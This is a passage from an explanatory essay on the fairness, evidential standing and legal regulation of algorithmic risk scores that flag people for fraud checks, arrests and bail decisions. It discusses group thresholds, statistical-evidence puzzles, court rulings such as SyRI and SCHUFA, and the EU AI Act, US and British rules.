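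Using the same threshold for every group can also be unlawful. Under the Equality Act, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the authority can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Savings of under £5 million in three years make proportionality harder to show.

### Separate thresholds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to choose a different threshold for each group so that error rates match. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that unequal error rates matter morally because they can indicate that a system is unfair to one group.

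Separate thresholds can correct a fault in the model. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 40 per cent chance of fraud for a 40-year-old but only a 23 per cent chance for a 60-year-old. Setting a higher threshold for older people would hold both groups to the same probability, as would recalibrating the scores for each age group. If the scores are already accurate, however, separate thresholds hold the groups to different probabilities. The office might then write to someone in Group B with a 20 per cent chance of a wrong claim but ignore someone in Group A with a 30 per cent chance, and the person in Group B could fairly object.

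One argument for different thresholds is that another needless check may do more harm to people who have already had many. If a wasted letter did £100 of harm in Group A instead of £50, the threshold there would rise from 17 to 29 per cent. But this argument applies to individuals rather than groups, because the number of past checks varies within each group. An office could instead raise the threshold for anyone whom investigators have recently cleared, without recording race or nationality.

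The law makes it harder to set separate thresholds by race than by age. In Britain, treating someone worse because of race is direct discrimination, and an authority generally can't justify it by pointing to a good aim, as it sometimes can when it treats people differently by age. American courts are also very suspicious of official decisions based on race, though Hellman argues that the law does not forbid every use of race within an algorithm to improve its accuracy.

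Separate thresholds are also hard to apply in practice, because many authorities don't know the race of the people they screen. In police face searches, a single threshold produced many more false positives for black women than for white men. To set different thresholds, police would need software to guess each person's race from a picture first. A better algorithm or a higher threshold for everyone would avoid the need to guess.

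### Predicting something else

Elzayn and colleagues' results suggest that changing the prediction target may be the best way to reduce a gap between groups when the old target poorly matched what the agency wants. If the purpose of tax audits is to recover unpaid tax, a model that predicts easily proved mistakes in small credits has the wrong target. Changing the target also raises fewer legal problems than separate thresholds because it requires no information about race at the time of selection.

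Larger cases may need more skilled staff, so an agency can subtract the cost of each audit from the money it expects to recover. Ignoring small errors could encourage more of them, so it can keep some random audits of small claims. Changing what the model predicts can also move the burden to another group. A benefit office that switched from predicting any error to predicting large overpayments might check more big families, since their awards are larger. It would have to test the new model for gaps between groups as carefully as the old one.

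### Drawing lots among similar scores

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that strict ranking can repeatedly exclude the same people from scarce resources, such as jobs. The argument also applies to enforcement, where strict ranking can repeatedly select the same people for investigation.

Suppose an office can check 200 of 600 people whose chances of having made a wrong claim are spread evenly between 15 and 20 per cent. Checking the 200 with the highest scores would find about 38 wrong claims, and choosing 200 by lottery would find about 35. The lottery would find about three fewer, but it would give each of the 600 people a one in three chance of a check. Under the scores, 200 people would be certain to be checked because of differences that another equally accurate model might reverse. The lottery would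 also let the office learn about people just below its usual threshold.

A public body has to give reasons for what it does, and the office's reason for choosing whom to investigate by lot is that it can't reliably tell these people apart. Some people would still consider this arbitrary, but it may be less insulting, because a letter sent by lot implies less about the person who gets it. Random selection doesn't remove a gap between groups, however. If Group A makes up 70 per cent of the 600, it will still receive about 70 per cent of the checks.

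Choosing people by lottery is suitable only for mild measures, such as a request for documents. If the evidence against two people is equally weak, the police should arrest neither of them, and a benefit office should keep paying both.

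## Is a high probability enough, and what does the law require?

Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, and only 10 paid to get in. The organisers pick one spectator, John, at random and sue him for the entrance fee. They issued no tickets, and nobody saw whether he paid or climbed the fence. There is a 99 per cent chance that he didn't pay, well above the 83 per cent that would justify stopping a claimant's payments in the earlier example. Yet most lawyers and philosophers think a court shouldn't hold him liable on that probability alone.

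In the original version, by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 499 of the 1,000 spectators had paid. The chance that a given spectator hadn't was 50.1 per cent, just enough for a civil court, which normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. The version with 10 payers comes from *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012), and suggests that raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If a 99 per cent probability were enough, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including the 10 against people who had paid.

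A fraud score is similar evidence. Even if a score of 99 per cent is well calibrated, the person who gets the letter may be the one in 100 who has broken no rule.

### What the 99 per cent lacks

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the missing element is a causal connection. In her main example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night, and Red Cab owns 6 in 10 of the town's taxis. A witness's statement that the taxi looked red is evidence about this accident, because a red taxi would have caused what the witness saw. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also count, because it could have caused the crash. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis neither caused the accident nor resulted from it.

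Thomson accepts some statistical evidence. For example, figures showing that an employer's workforce looks very different from the local population can support a rejected applicant's claim of discrimination, because the employer's prejudice could explain both the figures and the rejection.

On this view, our shift worker's file contains two kinds of evidence. The mismatch in the payroll report is evidence about her, even though it has an innocent explanation, because an undeclared job would cause such a mismatch. Her age is not evidence about her, because fraud can't change it. A model like Rotterdam's combines both kinds in one number, so an official who sees only the number can't tell which kind produced it.

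Enoch and colleagues propose a different test, which they call sensitivity. A finding is sensitive if the court probably wouldn't have made it had it been false. A finding based on the crowd figures fails this test, because the figures would have been almost the same if John had paid, and the court would still have found against him. A finding based on a video of John climbing the fence would pass, because the video probably wouldn't exist if he had paid.

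They don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children, either one that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. Instead, they distrust statistical evidence for the practical reason that it weakens the incentive to obey the law. If John knows that a court will hold him liable because most of the crowd didn't pay, he has no legal incentive to pay instead of climbing the fence.

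Analysts can use this argument to check a fraud score. They can take a sample of claims, change only the entries that would differ if the claimant had followed the rules, and see how much the scores change. If the scores hardly change because the model relies mainly on age, family size or command of Dutch, penalising people for high scores would give them little reason to report their income correctly.

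*Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples to both accounts and argues that both lead to the implausible conclusion that a wrongful conviction can never happen unless somebody is at fault. Enoch and colleagues accept that incentives vary between offences. Where the incentive argument fails, they see no practical reason to give statistical evidence less weight than other evidence of equal probability.

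### Isn't all evidence a matter of probability?

The main reply to these accounts is that ordinary evidence is statistical too. If an eyewitness is right about a bus's owner 70 per cent of the time, about 30 of every 100 buses she attributes to the Blue Bus Company belong to somebody else. A court may accept her word but refuse to rely on the fact that the company runs 70 per cent of local buses, although the risk of error is the same. Krauss (2022) argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that statistical evidence is sufficient for a conviction or a finding of liability.

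Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, makes a narrower case. Ross argues that refusing to use statistics may be a serious injustice to a person harmed by a drug or an industrial process when one of several companies is responsible and no evidence can show which. This is persuasive for an injured patient who can't get better evidence, but it gives much less support to a benefit agency, because the agency can usually ask for payslips and its losses are spread over all taxpayers.

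*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (Schauer, 2021) argues that the rodeo puzzle misdescribes how courts work. A court starts with a particular act and asks whether the defendant did it. Each gatecrasher climbed the fence at a different moment, so the organisers must prove that John made a particular entry. Without other evidence, the chance that he made any given entry is 1 in 1,000.

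Schauer's point matters here because many scores predict something vague, such as "illegality" in Rotterdam. Even if a score made an agency 99 per cent certain that something was wrong with a claim, the claimant could not answer the accusation until the agency said what she had failed to report, and when.

Schauer doubts that the law should always require proof of a specific offence. Suppose four women separately accuse a man of sexual assault, and each accusation has an 80 per cent chance of being true. If the accusations are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8 per cent, yet four separate juries might all acquit him. Similarly, a driver who covers 130 miles in 105 minutes must have broken a 65-mile-an-hour limit somewhere, even if nobody can say where.

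The speeding case is convincing because the driver can't be innocent, whereas a fraud score never rules out innocence. The authority can also usually get better evidence with little effort. If courts accepted the crowd's figures as proof, the rodeo's organisers would have little reason to issue tickets. Likewise, an agency that could penalise people on a score alone would have little reason to ask for payslips. It seems best to let a statistic justify a request for evidence, but to impose a penalty only when there is evidence of what the person did.

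### Predicting what people will do

Some authorities score people on what they might do in the future. For example, a judge may see a score for the chance that a defendant will commit a crime if released before trial. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that such systems should count as illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. Their argument applies to any system that uses machine learning to predict an individual's future and makes decisions about that person based on the prediction.

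They searched 387 news reports, papers and other documents, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight important ones in detail, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child welfare tool. They raised seven objections and found at least partial evidence for each in all eight cases. The table gives some of their examples. Their definition excludes scores for past violations, such as undeclared income, so the last column discusses whether each objection also applies to those scores.

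| Objection | Example | Does it apply to past violations? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting higher bail because of a risk score can make reoffending more likely | Less, since the office's response can't change what she earned in March |
| Developers can't measure what they care about | Arrests stand in for crimes | Yes, investigators' records stand in for fraud |
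| The training data don't match the people scored | Some courts used a risk tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data | Yes |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137 | Less, because the fact already exists and somebody can check it |
| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS had unequal false positive rates | Yes |
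| A proper appeal uses up the time the tool saves | Defendants can't correct the data COMPAS holds on them | Yes, but a payslip can settle many appeals |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Defendants can adapt their answers to COMPAS's questions | Yes |

The difference between past and future violations matters most to innocent people. Our shift worker can prove what she earned in March, but a man whom a model flags as likely to commit a robbery next year can't prove that he won't. If a judge detains him, no one can find out whether the prediction was right. A threshold acceptable for starting a check on a past violation may therefore be much too low for detaining someone over a future one.

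Some agencies use predictions about the future to decide whether to investigate something that may already have happened. Allegheny's model predicts events such as a child's placement in foster care within two years, and staff use it to decide whether to investigate an allegation. The investigation can establish whether the allegation is true, but it can't show whether the predicted event will occur.

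Supporters of predictive systems reply that some decisions need only a good prediction. Whether to carry an umbrella, for instance, depends on the chance of rain, which the umbrella doesn't affect. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem this simple. Finding past violations comes closer than most of their examples, but a prediction still doesn't settle whether to send a letter or stop someone's payments.

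A stronger reply is that human judges may do worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges released defendants with a 75 per cent risk of crime at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest defendants. By one estimate in the review, at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct.

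These findings weaken the case for relying on judges alone. But an algorithm's risk estimates depend on the same imperfect arrest records, and a judge may release someone for reasons the records don't contain. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. As alternatives, they suggest simple published categories, or lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, though they doubt that lotteries suit bail.

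Their demand that developers justify a system before using it is stronger than their general presumption against prediction. They would expect more justification from governments than from companies, for severe decisions than for mild ones, and for decisions that impose burdens than for those that offer opportunities. Enforcement usually calls for more justification on all three counts. The demand is also reasonable for scores that look for past violations, as is the similar demand for evidence that human review works.

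### Probable cause without a percentage

American police generally need "probable cause" to arrest someone or search a car. The Supreme Court has declined to set a numerical threshold for it.

In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police stopped a car with three men in it and found cash in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the back armrest. None of the men said whose it was, so the police arrested them all. Pringle, the front-seat passenger, later confessed, but argued that the police had no grounds to arrest him. If exactly one of the men was responsible, and nothing set them apart, each had a one in three chance of being guilty.

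The court unanimously upheld the arrest without relying on the arithmetic. It found it reasonable to infer that any or all of the men knew about the drugs and controlled them. It also said probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages" because it depends on all the circumstances.

*Florida v. Harris* (2013) is closer to the problem of machine-learning scores. A police dog named Aldo alerted at the door handle of a truck. An officer searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. Aldo later alerted to the same truck again, and a second search found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court required the police to produce records of how often the dog had been wrong in the field. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this as a fixed requirement.

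The court reasoned that field records miss the cars in which a dog fails to notice drugs, because the police don't usually search them. Records may also overstate the number of false alerts, since a dog may smell drugs that someone has hidden well or recently removed. It preferred controlled tests, in which the trainers know where the drugs are. If a genuine organisation has certified the dog after such a test, a judge can presume that its alert justifies a search, although the defendant can challenge the dog's reliability.

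The court was right that field records give a poor estimate of missed drugs. But the driver needs to know how often an alert is right, which controlled tests alone can't show. Suppose a dog alerts to 90 per cent of cars with drugs and 5 per cent of cars without them.

| Where the dog works | Share of cars with drugs | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test | 50% | 95% |
| Ordinary traffic | 2% | 27% |

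The dog is equally good in both places, but the base rate differs. Police usually have some suspicion before they call for a dog, so the real share would probably lie between these figures, and field records would help show where. The same applies to a face-matching system that did well in a laboratory.

American legal scholars disagree about whether courts should use numbers to decide probable cause. Max Minzner argued in *Putting Probability Back into Probable Cause* (2009) that judges should consider how often an officer's past searches found what the officer expected. In *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause* (2012), Orin Kerr argued that expressing probable cause as a percentage would make judges less accurate, because a warrant application contains only what the police chose to include. A judge's intuition can allow for what is missing, but a judge who had to calculate a probability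 might rely too heavily on the facts in the application.

Kerr's concern is reasonable when an officer describes unusual circumstances, but less persuasive when software has already applied a threshold, because the number affects the arrest whether or not the judge sees it. Judges, like mock juries, also disagree about what standards expressed in words mean. Thomson cites a survey in which almost a third of judges equated proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" with certainty, while more than two-thirds put it at 95 per cent or less.

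### Secret models, human review and scores that decide

European courts have dealt more directly with automated suspicion, mainly through privacy and data protection law.

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from tax, welfare and other offices to pick out people who might be committing fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that the law allowed it to use 17 broad categories of data. An agency replaced names with codes, compared the records with a list of risk indicators, and restored the identities of those who looked suspicious. The welfare ministry then examined their cases.

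The government kept the indicators, the algorithm and the ministry's method secret, even from the judges. It gave a few examples, such as a bank balance rising sharply within a year or a person owning several garages after having several vehicles. The court found no sign that SyRI used machine learning, though the legislation allowed it. Nobody had a duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

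In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is important and that governments may use new technology to do it. But the state had disclosed too little for them to check whether the intrusion was proportionate. They also saw a risk of bias linked to poverty or immigration background, because officials had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods.

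The court based its judgment on SyRI's lack of transparency rather than its accuracy. Nobody outside the government could have found out SyRI's precision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the ruling depends heavily on the facts of the case and offers little guidance on fraud detection in general.

The EU's Court of Justice did have an error rate when it ruled on airline passenger data in *Ligue des droits humains* in 2022. An EU directive requires airlines to send booking details to national authorities, which automatically compare them with databases and risk criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. The court noted that staff reviewing the automated matches in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five in six of the people identified had been matched wrongly. Precision was therefore at most 17 per cent.

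The court left the directive in force but narrowed the circumstances in which countries could use the data, and required a person to review each match individually before the authorities acted on it. The reviewer's conclusion takes priority over the computer's result. The court did not set a maximum error rate, but the risk criteria must take account of facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt. It also ruled out machine-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human involvement, partly because a passenger might never find out why the system had picked her.

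Low precision is easier to defend when a quick, private check removes the mistakes. At 17 per cent precision, acting on every match would make sense only if a false positive did at most a fifth as much harm as a missed case. That may be true when an official looks at a file, but hardly when the match leads to an interrogation at the airport. The court's solution therefore depends on how well the reviewers work, and experiments on human review have found that this varies a great deal.

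An authority could try to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve each one. The Court of Justice addressed a similar arrangement in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA said it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision.

The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that producing the score is itself such a decision when another organisation "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, and the bank that it didn't know how the score worked.

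The ruling makes it important for an enforcement agency to know how often its staff disagree with a score. The score is probably the decision in practice if caseworkers stop payments in 98 of 100 flagged cases without making enquiries, but probably not if they clear most flagged people after checking payslips. The agency would need to record these outcomes to show which is happening.

Article 22 has exceptions, including one for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate EU directive covers police investigations. The SyRI judges thought a risk report could significantly affect a person, but did not decide whether Article 22 applied. The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for an authority to argue that a report cannot count as a decision if an official reads it afterwards.

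### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned the use of AI systems to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. Profiling here means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone.

The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. This is close to Thomson's distinction, because the facts must be connected with what happened, and a man's age and neighbourhood are not enough. The ban doesn't cover a face search after a burglary, because police are looking for the person who committed a known crime.

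Other enforcement systems can fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, including many police tools and systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim essential benefits. The Act's preamble excludes systems for the administrative work of tax and customs authorities from the law-enforcement part of that category. A model that selects people for ordinary tax audits may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, although a wrong flag can cause a taxpayer weeks of work.

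The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them to be accurate enough for their purpose, test them against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and state their accuracy in the instructions. It doesn't specify what level of accuracy is enough. The developer of the hypothetical model in the 100,000-claim example could meet the duty to state accuracy by giving only its overall accuracy of 96.3 per cent, unless the technical standards or a regulator also required its precision, which is 29 per cent.

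People must be able to oversee these systems, and the people who do so must be trained to be aware of automation bias. For remote face matching, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and immigration authorities from this double check on the grounds that the check is disproportionate. Those authorities are the most likely to stop or detain someone after a wrong match.

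None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems such as benefit and police tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling remains in force.

### Rules in the United States and Britain

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets the main US federal rules. They cover "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services. A federal agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who run it, and give those affected a way to seek human review or appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

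The memorandum doesn't set a maximum error rate. It also depends on the words "principal basis", which raise the same difficulty as the SCHUFA case, because an agency might argue that a flag only produces a lead and that investigators decide what to do about it. It doesn't cover state and city bodies, such as Michigan's unemployment agency and Detroit's police, although they were responsible for some of the best-documented American false accusations.

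Britain regulates police face matching through a mixture of data protection, equality, human rights and policing law. In November 2026 the Home Office said it would replace this mixture with a statutory framework for biometrics and similar technologies, covering the police and other public bodies. A new regulator would take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs. The plan doesn't seem aimed at the fraud scores that benefit agencies use, because these don't identify people from their bodies or behaviour.

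The Home Office also promised independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. It promised a law to restrict facial recognition to cases where officers believe wanted people could be in the area. The government would write a legally binding code of practice in consultation with the regulator. If a force broke the rules, the regulator could seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology.

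This would improve on a system in which the data protection regulator learned of the national database's bias about 20 months late. But the announcement doesn't specify how large an error, or a gap between groups, would count as a failure. In the laboratory's tests, the threshold largely determined how often the current search software returned strangers, so testing the software without regulating its threshold would achieve little. The code could limit approval to the threshold tested, so a force would need a new test if it lowered the threshold.

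### Which rules limit errors?

| Rule | Sets a maximum error rate? | Requires someone to measure errors? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US probable cause | No | No, though a defendant can challenge reliability | A judge considers all the circumstances |
| Dutch SyRI judgment, 2020 | No | No | Enough transparency to check that the system is proportionate |
| EU passenger-data judgment, 2022 | No | No, though the court relied on official error figures | Individual human review of every match |
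| EU SCHUFA judgment, 2023 | No | No | Rights against a score that effectively decides |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Testing, stated accuracy and human oversight, plus a ban on some predictions |
| US federal memorandum, 2025 | No | Yes, for high-impact federal systems | Testing, monitoring and appeals |
| British plan, 2026 | Not so far | Yes, independent tests for bias | A regulator that can go to court |

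None of these rules sets a maximum error rate. The newer ones require testing, while the court rulings mostly cover what an authority must disclose or check. An authority can therefore follow every rule and still accuse many innocent people, as long as its reviewers approve the flags.

A single number in a statute wouldn't suit every action, since a limit strict enough for arrests would prevent useful letters about payslips. But a regulator could set different limits for different actions, such as forbidding an agency to stop payments unless at least 83 per cent of people at the threshold turn out to be true cases, or whatever figure the consequences of errors justify.

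An agency could easily evade a limit of this kind if it estimated precision only from its own records, because it could count unanswered letters as proven fraud. The testing duties in the AI Act and the American memorandum would be more useful if they required random checks and separate figures for unconfirmed cases. Courts could then ask for those figures when a person challenges a flag, much as American defendants can already try to obtain a drug dog's field records.
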